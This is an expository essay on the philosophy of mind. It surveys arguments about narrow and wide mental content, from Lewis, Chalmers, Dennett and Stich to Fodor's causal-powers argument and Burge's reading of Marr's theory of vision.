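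On this account, what the twins share does have truth conditions. Oscar's belief is true if the clear liquid around Oscar is wet, and his twin's belief is true if the clear liquid around his twin is wet. This may look like two conditions, but David Lewis had shown in 1979 how to treat them as one. He proposed that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Both twins ascribe to themselves the property of living among lakes of a clear liquid that is wet. In general, if F is the property that a believer x ascribes to himself,

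**x's belief is true ↔ x has F**

Lewis designed this proposal for beliefs about oneself and one's place in the world. Sam and Misha, for example, both ascribe to themselves the property of being ill. In 1994 he argued that such content is narrow and is the primary kind for explaining what people do. But he did not accept Fodor and Block's version of the compromise. According to Chalmers (2002) in *The Components of Content*, Lewis held that there is only one kind of content, and that beliefs seem to have wide content only because of how we report them.

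Descriptions can also differ between people whose beliefs we would report in the same words. Oscar, who has never heard of H₂O, and a chemist who thinks of water as H₂O both believe that water is wet, but their beliefs have different narrow contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a duplicate of the chemist on Twin Earth would also be thinking about water, because he thinks of it explicitly as H₂O, though he would be wrong to believe that the lakes there contained it.

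It is hard to write a description that twins are certain to share. Even "liquid" may have wide content, since on some planet the stuff that people call "liquid" could be very fine sand. Chalmers concluded that a description only roughly summarizes narrow content, and that one has to specify the content itself in another way.

### Ways the world might turn out to be

Chalmers began with what a thinker can rule out by reasoning alone. Oscar cannot discover that water is H₂O without investigating the world. For all he can tell by reasoning, the lakes around him might contain XYZ. If he learned that they had always contained it, he should conclude that water is XYZ.

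A scenario is a possibility of this kind with every detail filled in. Chalmers usually represents it as a centred world, a possible world with one individual and one time marked as its centre. To suppose that a scenario is actual is to suppose that one is that individual and that it is now that time. Chalmers explains in *The Nature of Narrow Content* why the centre is necessary. If a world has H₂O on one planet and XYZ on another, someone could know every objective fact about that world without knowing which liquid was in his own lakes, or whether today was Tuesday.

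The narrow content of a thought T is then its epistemic intension, a function E from scenarios to truth values:

**E(W) = true if anyone who accepts that W is actual must rationally accept T**

**E(W) = false if anyone who accepts that W is actual must rationally reject T**

The thinker doesn't have to be able to work this out, because Chalmers means ideal reasoning. One also has to describe W without words like "water", whose reference can differ between twins. Otherwise the description could settle in advance that XYZ is not water.

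The following table compares Chalmers's function with Fodor's for a thought that Oscar and his twin would each express with "there is water in my pool".

| Scenario | Fodor's function gives the condition that | Does this hold in the scenario? | Chalmers's function gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₂O in the lakes and in the pool | the pool contains H₂O | yes | true |
| XYZ in the lakes and in the pool | the pool contains XYZ | yes | true |
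| XYZ in the lakes, H₂O in the pool | the pool contains XYZ | no | false |

The values are the same for both twins. If Oscar or his twin learned that his lakes were full of XYZ and that his pool held a different liquid, he should deny that there was water in his pool. Chalmers thinks that even a brain in a vat could share this content if it were an exact duplicate of Oscar's.

Fodor's function gives a truth condition for each scenario, and one must then check whether the scenario meets it. Chalmers's function gives "true" or "false" directly, so it amounts to a truth condition itself. The twins' shared thought is true if the function assigns "true" to the thinker's actual situation.

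Chalmers's proposal differs from a simple combination of Fodor's two steps. Robert Stalnaker had already defined that combination, which he called a diagonal proposition, and it corresponds to the third column of the table. The third and fourth columns agree in these three scenarios. But Fodor's function gives the truth condition that a thought has in a context, so it applies only to contexts that contain the thought, whereas a scenario need not contain it. For example, "someone is thinking" is true in every context in which anyone thinks it, but Chalmers counts it as false at a scenario that contains no thoughts. "I am a philosopher" is true at a scenario centred on Immanuel Kant, whatever Kant is thinking about at the time.

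Fodor took wide contents for granted and defined narrow content as a function that yields them, whereas Chalmers defines narrow content first and derives wide content from it. The epistemic intension of Oscar's concept of water picks out H₂O in the actual scenario. If Kripke and Putnam are right, the concept then applies only to H₂O when Oscar considers how things might have been. He should accept that if the lakes in fact contain XYZ, then water is XYZ. Once he has learned some chemistry, he should also accept that if the lakes had contained XYZ, water would still have been H₂O. The second judgement relies on a fact about his surroundings and the first does not, so Chalmers treats only the first as a guide to narrow content.

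The same method works for Burge's patient, who uses "arthritis" for whatever others use it for. If he accepts that the people around him use the word only for a disease of the joints, he should give up the belief that he has arthritis in his thigh. If he accepts that they use it more broadly, he can keep the belief. His counterpart in the imagined community should draw the same conclusions from the same suppositions, so the two share an epistemic intension. The patient's disposition to defer helps determine his narrow content, but the usage he defers to does not. Chalmers thinks the patient's thought is probably neither true nor false in a scenario where nobody uses the word.

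Chalmers wanted his account to explain when a person's thoughts are rational as well as why twins act alike. He applied it to Kripke's example of Pierre, who hears in France that a city called "Londres" is pretty, and believes it. Pierre later moves to London, finds it ugly, and never realises that it is the same city. The wide contents of his two beliefs contradict each other, but he has not reasoned badly. Chalmers can explain this because the two beliefs are true together at some scenarios, such as one in which "Londres" names a beautiful city in India. Epistemic intensions are less useful for mathematics. "2 + 2 = 4" and "pi is irrational" are true at every scenario and so have the same epistemic intension, although many people know the first and not the second. Chalmers suggested that a finer division of possibilities might separate them.

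The account relies throughout on what a thinker ought to conclude, and Chalmers regards it as an open question whether anyone can explain this in terms of how the brain works. Block hoped to describe conceptual roles without any notion of meaning, which would answer that question if he succeeded. But he had to decide whether a role consists of the inferences people ought to make or the ones they do make, including mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy. Block wrote that he preferred not to comment, partly because he was not sure what to say.

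## Dennett's notional worlds and Stich's psychology without content

Fodor, Block and Chalmers each tried to give every belief a narrow content of its own. Daniel Dennett and Stephen Stich agreed that ordinary belief reports distinguish between twins, and that a psychologist should also be able to say what twins have in common. Dennett described the whole organism by the surroundings it is prepared for, while Stich wanted psychologists to describe inner states without mentioning what they are about. Neither thought that what twins share is a second kind of content attached to each belief.

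### The world an organism is prepared for

Dennett (1982), in *Beyond belief*, started from the organism alone. If biologists received an unfamiliar animal and knew nothing about where it came from, they might work out what sort of place would suit it by studying its body and nervous system. An organism's notional world is the environment, or class of environments, that it best fits as it is now constituted. Its notional attitudes are its beliefs and desires described in terms of that world.

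Dennett allowed that a notional world could be thoroughly nasty, as long as the organism is prepared to cope with it. Someone who bolts the door every night against burglars has a notional world that contains burglars, and a child who leaves out a carrot for the reindeer has one that contains Santa Claus.

If NW(x, w) is the notional world of organism x in possible world w, then

**Int(x, w₁) = Int(y, w₂) → NW(x, w₁) = NW(y, w₂)**

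because only the organism's internal make-up determines what it is prepared for. Oscar and his twin are both ready for lakes of a clear, drinkable liquid. Since neither knows any chemistry, their notional world could contain either H₂O or XYZ. Pierre, who never realised that Londres was London, has a notional world with two cities where the actual world has one.

For most realists, a narrow content belongs to a particular item in the head, such as a sentence in an inner code. A notional world contains the things the organism is set up to deal with, not representations of them, just as Sherlock Holmes's London contains hansom cabs and not sentences about them. Readers can describe that London without supposing that it exists, and Dennett thought psychologists could describe a subject's notional world in the same way. Two organisms whose brains work quite differently may share a notional world,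 because they may be prepared for the same surroundings.

Dennett also doubted that each belief has an exact proposition as its content. Philosophers had wanted propositions to be true or false in their own right, to have parts that determine which things they concern, and to be something a mind can grasp, so that grasping one helps explain what a person does. Twin Earth suggests that nothing meets all these conditions, because what the twins both grasp doesn't determine which liquid they are thinking about.

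There may be no fact about which proposition an animal believes. Konrad Lorenz's goslings, for example, followed him because he was the first large moving thing they saw after hatching. Such a gosling best fits a world in which the first large moving thing it sees is its mother. It might believe that Lorenz is its mother, that he is a goose, or only that he is safe to follow. All three reports may fit its brain and behaviour equally well, and there is no reason to expect any English sentence to fit exactly. Dennett would say there is nothing further to discover, and he thought the same could be true of people.

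This supports his view that ascribing beliefs is a matter of interpretation. An observer chooses a sentence of her own language that roughly describes part of the world the subject is prepared for, and how rough the description can be depends on why she wants to know. But she can't ascribe whatever she likes, because there are objective facts about which surroundings the subject could cope with.

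### Choosing the notional world

Realists object that Dennett needs a rule for choosing the notional world, and that fitness is not a good one. Human blood clots, so people are prepared for cuts, but a newborn baby doesn't believe that there are sharp objects. Dennett could count only preparation that depends on how the organism represents things, but he would then need the account of representation that the realists were trying to supply. Mistakes in mathematics cause a different problem. A man who is convinced that 91 is prime is not prepared for any possible world, because 91 is 7 × 13 in all of them.

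There may also be too many worlds that fit. Fodor pointed out in 1978 that one program could, in principle, simulate both the Six-Day War and a game of chess. Dennett's best answer is probably his discussion of a thermostat in *True Believers*. A simple thermostat could control many things besides the temperature of a room, so there is little reason to say that it has beliefs about a room. But if engineers give it an eye that can detect shivering occupants, and enough geography to conclude that the weather is probably cold if it is in Winnipeg in December, it could do fewer other jobs. As they add more, the device would fit fewer and fewer worlds.

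On this answer, a human being fits only a narrow range of worlds, because humans have far more connections with the world than any thermostat. That may be enough to predict what someone will do. It will not satisfy a realist who thinks each belief has one definite content, but Dennett had already rejected that assumption.

### The principle of autonomy

Stich's more drastic conclusion relied on a principle that many of his opponents accepted. Stich (1978), in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, called it the principle of psychological autonomy. According to this principle, a psychological theory that explains behaviour may use only properties that a person shares with any replica, meaning an atom-for-atom copy. If Exp(x, w) stands for all the properties of x in w that such a theory may use, then

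**Int(x, w₁) = Int(y, w₂) → Exp(x, w₁) = Exp(y, w₂)**

where Int covers only the current, internal, physical properties of each. The principle therefore excludes a person's history as well as her surroundings. Someone may remember seeing the Watergate hearings on television, while a replica built years later only seems to remember them. Stich thought this difference was irrelevant to explaining what either of them does. He thought the same of the difference between knowing something and merely believing it.

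Stich argued that many ordinary beliefs fail the same test.

1. A psychological theory that explains behaviour may use only properties that replicas share.
2. If one person's belief is true and another's is false, they are not the same belief.
3. Replicas can have corresponding beliefs of which one is true and the other false.
4. So a psychological theory that explains behaviour may not use the property of having such a belief.

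He supported the third step with four examples.

| What both would say | True for | False for |
|---|---|---|
| "I have tasted a Château d'Yquem, 1962" | Stich | a replica of him made a moment ago |
| "It is the 20th century and there are many strawberry farms nearby" | Stich today | Stich after a century or two frozen in Iceland |
| "Saul Kripke was born in Nebraska" | Stich | his double on a distant planet, whose "Kripke" comes from another state |
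| "Lizards dissolve in water" | a man on a planet with XYZ, where some lizards do dissolve in it | his double on Earth in 1700 |

The argument therefore covers most beliefs about oneself, where and when one is, other people and natural kinds. Stich did not claim that it refutes the idea of a science based on beliefs and desires, since there could still be laws about other beliefs. But we expect to find such laws mainly because everyday explanations seem good, as when we say that a man ran to the phone because he believed he had won the lottery. If psychologists can't turn most of those explanations into laws, Stich thought, the idea of such a science loses much of its appeal.

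A defender of narrow content will say that each of these beliefs combines a purer belief, which replicas share, with some relation to the world. Stich accepted that replicas share some state, but because that state would not determine which person, place or time was in question, he concluded that it "has no truth value, is not referential, and does not represent anything". He thought this was more than enough reason not to call it a belief.

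This is too quick, because it depends on the second step, and Stich admitted in an appendix that intuition does not clearly support that step. If Jones and Smith each believe that he himself will win the next presidential election, it is natural to say either that they have the same belief or that they have different ones. Stich therefore relied on the view that a belief is a relation to an abstract object, such as a proposition, that has the same truth value for everyone in a given world. Lewis's 1979 proposal abandons that view, since it lets Stich and his replica both ascribe to themselves the property of having tasted the wine, although only Stich has it.

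### Replacing a person with a replica

In 1978 Stich mostly took the principle of autonomy for granted, but he argued for it in his 1983 book, *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. Suppose that someone kidnaps Stich and leaves a replica in his place. The replica does everything that Stich would have done, and nobody notices the switch, including the replica. Psychologists want to explain behaviour, and the two behave alike, so any property that one has and the other lacks must be irrelevant to psychology.

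Stich and his replica behave differently in one sense. Stich can sell his car, whereas the replica can only make the same movements, because he doesn't own it. Stich replied that psychologists need to explain behaviour only under descriptions that would also apply to a replica in the same setting. He gave the example of a robot on a car production line performing its millionth weld. A new, exact copy of the robot would be performing its first. Engineers can explain how the robot welds without a theory that distinguishes the two, because how many welds it has done is a separate question.

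### The price of Fodor's premise

In *Paying the price for methodological solipsism*, his 1980 commentary on Fodor, Stich complained that Fodor wanted psychologists to ignore truth and reference but still explain behaviour by what people believe and want. Ordinary belief reports are sensitive to reference even when they are opaque, as Fodor himself had found with Sam and Misha. Stich therefore thought that psychologists who accept the formality condition have to give up generalisations about beliefs as we ordinarily describe them, and that Fodor had not accepted this consequence of his premise.

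Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, called the difficulty "Stich's puzzle". If mental processes respond only to form, it is unclear why the laws of psychology should mention content. Fodor later answered that the laws mention content and formal processes make them hold. Similarly, a shopkeeper's till obeys the laws of addition, although its parts respond only to electrical signals. Fodor's answer is coherent, but it works only if form and content match closely enough, which is partly why he introduced narrow content.

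### Describing states by their form

Stich paid the price himself. According to his syntactic theory of mind, psychologists should map the states that cause behaviour onto formulas in such a way that causal relations among the states correspond to formal relations among the formulas. Some of these states have the causes and effects typical of beliefs, and others have those typical of desires. If b(s, F) means that subject s has a belief-like state mapped to formula F, one law might be

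**b(s, "P → Q") and b(s, "P") ⇒ b(s, "Q")**

where the double arrow means that the states on the left cause the state on the right. The law doesn't say what P and Q are about, or that they are about anything. Nor does it imply that anyone could find little formulas by looking at the brain. As Stich explained in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, a brain state has a syntactic type because of how it interacts with other states, not because of its shape.

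The twin cases were only one of Stich's reasons for preferring such laws. *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of the 1983 book, analyses what we do when we report a belief. Roughly, to say that someone believes that p is to say that she is in a state like the one that would normally lead us to say "p" ourselves. How alike the two states must be depends on who is speaking and why. Stich therefore thought everyday psychology too vague and too relative to the observer for scientific use, whatever its merits in ordinary life. Marras considered this a subtler charge than Paul and Patricia Churchland's, who dismissed everyday psychology as a degenerating theory.

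Stich's main example was based on a real woman, Mrs T, who was born in 1880 and was deeply shocked by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. Shortly before her death, she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but not whether assassinated people die or whether she herself was dead. Stich thought we would no longer say she believed McKinley was assassinated, although there was no definite moment when she stopped believing it. Yet if someone told her that McKinley was buried in Ohio if he was assassinated, she might well conclude that he was buried in Ohio. The syntactic law covers that inference, but a law about what people believe seems not to apply to her.

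### What a syntactic theory leaves out

Realists reply that purely formal laws miss what differently built thinkers have in common. In an example Dennett gave in 1981, Jacques shoots his uncle in Trafalgar Square, and Sherlock arrests him on the spot. Tom reads about it in the *Guardian* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed murder in Trafalgar Square, and we can predict that each will say so if he is asked and wants to be truthful. Their brains may have reached this belief by very different routes and may store it in different codes. A psychologist who can't mention the belief's content may have four separate explanations and no way of saying what they have in common.

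Stich could answer that the four men's states have the same syntactic type if they interact with other states in the same way. But Tom and Boris probably have different opinions about the police, the French and much else, and so draw different conclusions from the news. Stich would have to say which differences matter, just as Block would have to for conceptual roles. His theory may then be as vague as the one he wanted to replace.

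Other critics thought that form alone could not explain as much as Stich wanted. Devitt accepted formal laws for inferences from one thought to another, but argued that psychologists need more than syntax to explain how perception leads to thought and how thought leads to action. In *The Language of Thought*, Crane argued against postulating an inner syntax without semantics. We call a symbol "and" because of what it contributes to the truth of sentences containing it, and without truth it is unclear why any brain state should count as a sentence.

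Stich later changed his mind about how much of psychology his theory covered. In *Replies to Critics*, he wrote that he had "rather naïvely assumed" that all serious psychology would become computational. Instead, psychologists had made important discoveries about how people form beliefs and preferences, and about how children come to understand other minds, and had described these discoveries in terms of beliefs and desires. Stich concluded that scientific psychology apparently has a use for content, though he warned that these psychologists might not mean quite what we ordinarily mean by it. He could not explain how they had succeeded with such a vague notion. Their success is stronger evidence against his 1983 conclusion than any of the philosophical objections, because he had predicted that such a science would run into trouble.

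Realists can also reject the principle of autonomy. Stich reported in 1978 that he had yet to find a psychologist who doubted it, but some of the same psychologists favoured explanations that it rules out, so their agreement is weak evidence. His replacement argument is better, but it assumes that psychologists need to explain only the behaviour that replicas share. That is plausible for a robot's welds but less obvious for a man who has spent his life drinking water, if we want to understand how he deals with water. Critics such as Burge also denied that states with the same causal powers must be the ones that replicas share.

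## Whether explaining behaviour requires states that twins share

Stich's principle of autonomy requires psychologists who explain behaviour to treat replicas alike. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor tried to derive a similar conclusion from the way all scientists classify things. If he was right, psychologists have to sort beliefs by something twins share, so narrow content is the only kind they can use. Otherwise, wide content might be enough to explain what people do, and there would be much less reason to look for narrow content.

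### The argument from causal powers

Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, quotes the main passages of Fodor's argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Scientists sort things by their causal powers, meaning what those things can bring about.
2. Two states have the same causal powers if and only if they would have the same effects in every context that the laws of nature allow.
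3. The twins' corresponding mental states would have the same effects in every such context.
4. So a scientific psychology must count those states as the same.
5. The states differ in wide content, so a scientific psychology does not sort states by wide content.

If Eff(m, c) stands for the effects that state m would have in context c, the second step says that

**m₁ and m₂ have the same causal powers ↔ Eff(m₁, c) = Eff(m₂, c) for every context c that the laws of nature allow**

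When Oscar asks for "water" he gets H₂O, and when his twin asks he gets XYZ. According to Fodor, this doesn't show that their states have different causal powers, because each would get what the other gets if they changed places. Similarly, if you can lift a chair and I can't lift one nailed to the floor, that doesn't show that you are stronger than I am.

Fodor defended the third step by pointing out that a person's surroundings can change what his mental states cause only by changing his body. The twins' bodies are the same, so if their mental states had different causal powers, the liquid in the lakes would have to affect those powers without affecting the twins' nervous systems. Fodor thought this would make mental causation unintelligible.

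Fodor used a coin to show that some relations make no difference to causal powers. He defined every particle in the universe as an H-particle when a certain dime of his is heads up, and as a T-particle when it is tails up. He can then change every particle from one kind to the other by turning over the dime. He said that a physics that used this distinction would be "mad". But he accepted classifications based on relations that do affect causal powers. A planet is a planet because of its relation to a star, and astronomers are right to use this classification because being a planet affects a body's path and so what it can collide with. Fodor claimed that living near XYZ instead of H₂O is like the position of the coin, in that it makes no difference to a person's causal powers.

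Egan thinks the real fault of H-particles is that they explain nothing. Ordinary physics already explains everything H-particles and T-particles do, so the new terms only redescribe it. If wide content is equally useless, psychologists should give it up, but they can find out whether it is only by comparing explanations that use it with explanations that don't.

### Drilling for water

An externalist can reply that the twins do not behave alike. When their wells run dry, Oscar drills for water and his twin drills for XYZ. If these are different kinds of behaviour, the twins' states have different effects and the third step is false. To defend this reply, the externalist has to say that we classify actions partly by their setting, as when the same movement of a pen is signing a lease in one office and practising a signature in another. He can't appeal to a difference in the two men's intentions,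 because whether their intentions differ is the point in dispute.

Fodor first replied that this argument would prove too much. The twins' brain states also cause their drilling, so if the drilling differs in kind, their brain states must differ in causal powers too. Neurologists would then, absurdly, have to classify identical brain states differently because the liquid in the lakes is different.

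Egan illustrates the problem with this using two answering machines. A company makes a machine for single people that says "I love you. Please leave a message." It makes another for the Isle of View Hotel that says "Isle of View. Please leave a message." The two messages sound the same, so the machines can be physically identical. A linguist will count the messages as different even though an engineer will count the machines as the same. The messages differ because of where the machines are, so the machines need not have different powers. In the same way, the twins' behaviour could differ in kind although their brain states do not.

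But Egan's example also undermines the externalist's reply. If a difference in setting is enough to make the twins' behaviour different, we don't need a difference in their mental states to explain it. The externalist has to show that different mental states explain the drilling better than a shared state and a difference between the planets.

Fodor also pointed out that someone could defend the coin physics in the same way, by saying that H-particles cause H-particle interactions and T-particles cause T-particle interactions. To rule this out without ruling out planets, he needed a general test for which relations affect causal powers, and he proposed one in 1991. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a relational property is irrelevant to any outcome that it is logically connected to.

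For example, if a man has a sister, his children have an aunt. His exact duplicate, who has no sister, may have exactly similar children with no aunt on their father's side. Having a sister doesn't give a man the power to produce a special kind of child, because the difference between the children follows from what "aunt" means. Being a planet, by contrast, affects what a body bumps into as a matter of physics, not of meaning. Fodor thought that the twins' drilling was like the case of the children. If drilling counts as drilling for water because a desire for water led to it, then Oscar's desire is guaranteed to cause drilling for water and his twin's is guaranteed not to. The difference in their behaviour is therefore no evidence that their desires have different powers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*,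 Chalmers also held that such relations are typically conceptual and not causal.

The test seems to exclude too much, because the meaning of a desire for gold also guarantees that any drilling it leads to is drilling for gold. Yet Fodor surely wanted to say that a desire for gold and a desire for water have different causal powers. He can reply that these desires also differ in effects that their meaning doesn't guarantee. Someone who wants gold will drill in different places from someone who wants water, and won't try to drink what he finds. Oscar and his twin would drill in the same places and drink whatever came up.

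This reply is reasonable, but it limits what the 1991 test can show. The test rules out "drilling for water" as evidence of a difference between the twins, and so would answer one objection to the third step. It can't establish that step, because the twins' states also have different effects that are not matters of meaning. Oscar's drilling, for example, fills his bucket with H₂O. To set these effects aside, Fodor still has to insist that we compare the twins in the same surroundings. *Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) is more critical, arguing that Fodor interpreted his condition inconsistently and that no consistent interpretation gives the result he wanted.

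### How other sciences classify things

Burge argued in 1989 that we typically identify a thing's causal powers relative to its normal environment. He imagined an organ similar to a heart whose function is to pump waste. Even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other, it would be reasonable to count them as different kinds of organ.

Egan gives further examples. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by how they formed. If animals evolved that matched the extinct pterodactyl in everything but ancestry, biologists would count them as a new species. Species also figure in biological laws, such as Cope's Law, according to which unspecialised species tend to avoid extinction longer than specialised ones.

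The philosopher Ron McClamrock argued that such cases are common in the sciences of complex systems. What a stretch of DNA contributes to an organism depends on where it lies in the genome, so two chemically identical stretches can be different genes. Two identical valves can serve as the intake and the exhaust of one engine. McClamrock concluded that whether two things have the same causal powers depends on how we classify them. The two stretches of DNA have the same powers when classified as molecules, but may have different powers when classified as genes. Likewise, the twins' states might have the same powers when classified as brain states but different powers when classified as beliefs.

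Burge wrote that "Causation is local", but he denied that classification has to be local too. A belief of Oscar's can be a brain state that moves his muscles in the ordinary way, even if it counts as a belief about water because of something outside him. The liquid in the lakes therefore doesn't have to act on the twins' minds by some mysterious route. Fodor can still ask what we gain by classifying beliefs this way, since a rock counts as sedimentary because of how it formed, and that isn't what makes it break a window.

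McClamrock argued that identifying a desire by its actual object helps us predict where people will end up. Suppose Oscar is in Chicago and wants to drive to Cleveland. His twin wants to drive to the city he calls "Cleveland", which on Twin Earth lies to the west. Neither has looked up the route, so nothing in their heads reflects this difference yet, and they may both start by heading south and taking the same exit. But anyone who knows where Oscar wants to go can predict that he will end up driving east, before Oscar knows this, because he will follow maps, road signs and the advice of people at petrol stations. Fodor could explain the whole journey by the states that the twins share plus the signs each of them meets. But to predict the journey this way, we would need to know in advance what those signs would be, whereas to predict it from Oscar's desire, we need to know only where Cleveland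 is.

Fodor argued against wide classification with a puzzle he credited to Block. A psychologist wants to know why people prefer some foods to others. Oscar prefers brisket to gruel, while his twin prefers what his own community calls "brisket", which is something slightly different. If the psychologist counts these as different preferences, she has to list the language people speak as a cause of food preferences, alongside their genes and early training, which Fodor thought mad. McClamrock replied that language may be such a cause. Oscar may choose brisket because he has heard that "brisket" is healthier than other meats or more impressive to serve to guests, and he relies on other people to tell him which meat that is. How his community uses the word could then affect what he buys at the deli. It would matter much less in a blind tasting, where he has only the flavour to go on, and McClamrock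 accepted that psychologists may legitimately study that kind of preference too.

In other cases wide content seems to add nothing. Loar imagined finding a diary without knowing whether its author lived on Earth or Twin Earth. One entry reads, "No swimming today; the water is too rough." We understand why the author stayed out of the sea, and learning which liquid was in it would not improve the explanation. If we explained the behaviour of the two possible authors differently, we would miss what they had in common. Egan thinks Loar is right about this much. The example shows that some good explanations apply equally to both twins, which is weaker than Fodor's conclusion that all scientific explanations of behaviour must do so.

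### Cracks, shadows and Marr's theory of vision

In 1986 Burge argued that an actual psychological theory, David Marr's 1982 theory of vision, classified states by their relations to the world. Many psychologists and philosophers admired Marr's theory, and Francescotti notes that Patricia Kitcher and Robert Van Gulick also cited it in support of externalism.

Marr wanted to explain how the visual system works out the three-dimensional shapes of things from the flat images on the retinas. He described the system at three levels: the function it computes, the procedure it uses to compute that function, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. An image alone does not determine what shape produced it, so Marr supposed that the system relies on built-in assumptions that are generally true of our world, such as that things are rigid. Shimon Ullman proved that if an object is rigid,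 three distinct views of four of its points that do not all lie in one plane are enough to determine how those points are arranged in space. Since most things around us are rigid, a system that assumes rigidity will usually get their shapes right.

Burge's argument, slightly shortened, was this:

1. Marr's theory explains vision by states that represent things.
2. The theory identifies what a state represents by what normally causes it in the perceiver's world.
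3. So if something else had normally caused the state, it would have represented something else.
4. Something else could have caused it without any difference in the perceiver's eyes or nervous system.
5. So the theory would attribute different visual states to some internal duplicates.

Burge illustrated this with an example about shadows and cracks, in which peculiar optical laws leave no visible shadows in the twin's world. According to Burge, the first man's visual state represents a shadow and his twin's represents a crack. When the first man occasionally looks at a crack, he misperceives it as a shadow.

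Farkas doubted whether the fourth step was possible if the laws of nature had to be very different, because our bodies depend on those laws too. But Burge's argument doesn't need different laws. It would be enough if the second man happened to live among cracked walls under very even light.

In 1989 Gabriel Segal rejected the second step. He said that both men's states represent the same thing, a "crackdow", a word Farkas later borrowed. Segal accepted that Marr's theory is about representation but thought the contents it assigns are narrow. He argued that what a state represents at one stage of visual processing is tightly constrained by what the next stage uses. If no later stage treats cracks and shadows differently, there is no reason to say the state represents one rather than the other. On this view the first man makes no mistake when he looks at a crack, because a crack is a crackdow.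 That is a fault only if the theory requires a mistake here, and it is hard to see why it would if nothing the man does ever depends on the difference between cracks and shadows.

Egan rejected the first step. Many of the items that Marr's early stages work on are features of the image, such as blobs and lines, and Marr said that some of them are not "physically meaningful". He often described the later items in terms of things in the world, but Egan thinks these descriptions help readers understand the theory and are not part of it. She asks us to imagine moving someone to an environment where, according to Burge, their visual states would come to have different contents. Their visual system would still compute the same functions by the same procedures, and it seems implausible that Marr's theory would stop being true of them.

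For the same reason, Egan doesn't think that Marr's theory needs Segal's narrow contents. A content that covered everything that could normally cause a given state would be an enormous list of alternatives. It could explain the next stage of processing no better than the uninterpreted state does.

Egan is persuasive about the mechanism, but she also thinks that a theory of vision should help us understand how seeing contributes to our success in dealing with the world. Marr's descriptions of the environment do that. If most things stretched and bent as they moved, the same processes would often give the wrong shapes. To explain why they give the right shapes here, a psychologist has to mention that things here are mostly rigid. This explanation depends on the environment, but it doesn't follow that the states themselves must be classified by the environment, since a psychologist can describe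 the mechanism in one part of the explanation and the environment in another.

Egan concludes that whether a theory needs states that twins share depends on the theory's purpose. Psychologists who want to describe the mechanism behind an ability will probably classify states so that twins share them, while social psychologists, who want to explain how people behave in a particular setting, probably will not. Burge still disagrees about vision, and holds that perceptual psychologists were assuming his view all along without stating it.

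### Fodor's change of mind

By 1994 Fodor no longer thought that psychology needed narrow content. In *The Elm and the Expert* he proposed that psychological laws might be stated using only wide content, meaning what thoughts refer to and the conditions under which they are true. He argued that the usual objections to this proposal were unconvincing and that narrow content might therefore be superfluous, but he did not claim to prove the proposal.

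Brook (2007), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, complains that Fodor has come to underrate narrow content by treating it as a last resort. Brook finds it intuitive that our thoughts would keep their contents whatever our surroundings, and that we are aware of many of those contents in a way that is hard to explain if they are wide.

Fodor had to deal with two kinds of case that had seemed to require narrow content. The first involves twins, because laws about wide content apply differently to each twin. The second kind, called Frege cases, includes Oedipus, who thinks of the same woman in two ways that these laws fail to distinguish.

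Fodor answered that twins hardly ever occur. He thought that XYZ was contrary to the laws of nature, since nothing with a different chemical structure could behave just like water. This is a fair point against his own earlier argument, which compared causal powers only in contexts that the laws of nature allow. It doesn't cover every case, and Fodor mentioned jade, a name that people have used for two different minerals. He regarded such cases as accidents and thought that psychologists would lose nothing important if their laws failed to group the people involved together.

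Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, argues that Fodor had not really given up narrow content. In Fodor's theory, what a mental symbol refers to depends on what would cause someone to use it, not on what has caused it in the past. This was how he explained thoughts about unicorns, which have never caused anything. Aydede imagines two communities in separate parts of a wood before modern chemistry. One has H₂O, and the other has a different liquid that neither community could distinguish from H₂O. People in both communities would apply their "water" symbol to either liquid, so Fodor's theory implies that the symbol refers in both to anything that is H₂O or the other liquid. If so, twins in the two communities share even their supposedly wide contents.

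Fodor suggested that a liquid doesn't count if it is too far away for a person ever to reach. Aydede asks what to say if the only obstacle is a taboo against crossing a mountain pass, or if the community's descendants will be able to make the journey in twenty generations. Any cut-off seems arbitrary. Fodor had also suggested that people intend "water" to apply to a single kind of stuff, and would stop applying it to the second liquid if they could distinguish the two. But they could distinguish them only after learning some chemistry, which would change their dispositions, so how they would use the symbol then doesn't show what it refers to now. Aydede concludes that Fodor's new wide content is more or less equivalent to the function from contexts to truth conditions that he had called narrow content in 1987, and adds that this may be a welcome result.

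Frege cases were more awkward for Fodor, because in 1980 he had used Oedipus to argue that psychologists should not sort thoughts by reference alone. One psychological rule is that people who want something, and believe they can bring it about, will try to do so, other things being equal. Oedipus wants not to marry his mother and believes he can avoid it. If we sort his thoughts by reference alone, the rule predicts that he will try to avoid marrying Jocasta, yet he marries her. Fodor now said that the marriage was an exception to the rule and not a counterexample, just as a feather's slow fall is no counterexample to the law of falling bodies.

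To justify this, he argued that people normally act as they would if they had all the relevant information. Aydede and Robbins (2001), in *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations*, set out his premises:

1. You cannot choose A over B unless you believe that you would prefer A to B if you knew all the facts.
2. An action succeeds only by accident unless the beliefs behind it are true.
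3. No psychology of belief and desire can treat the normal success of rational actions as an accident.

Fodor concluded that any such psychology, whether it uses wide or narrow content, has to treat cases like that of Oedipus as aberrations.

Aydede and Robbins argue that the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises support the claim that rational actions tend to succeed and that this is no accident, but they don't imply that psychological laws should leave out the rational actions that fail. Oedipus is usually rational, and in this case he has good reasons for his beliefs. Audiences can follow Sophocles' play because they understand why Oedipus acts as he does.

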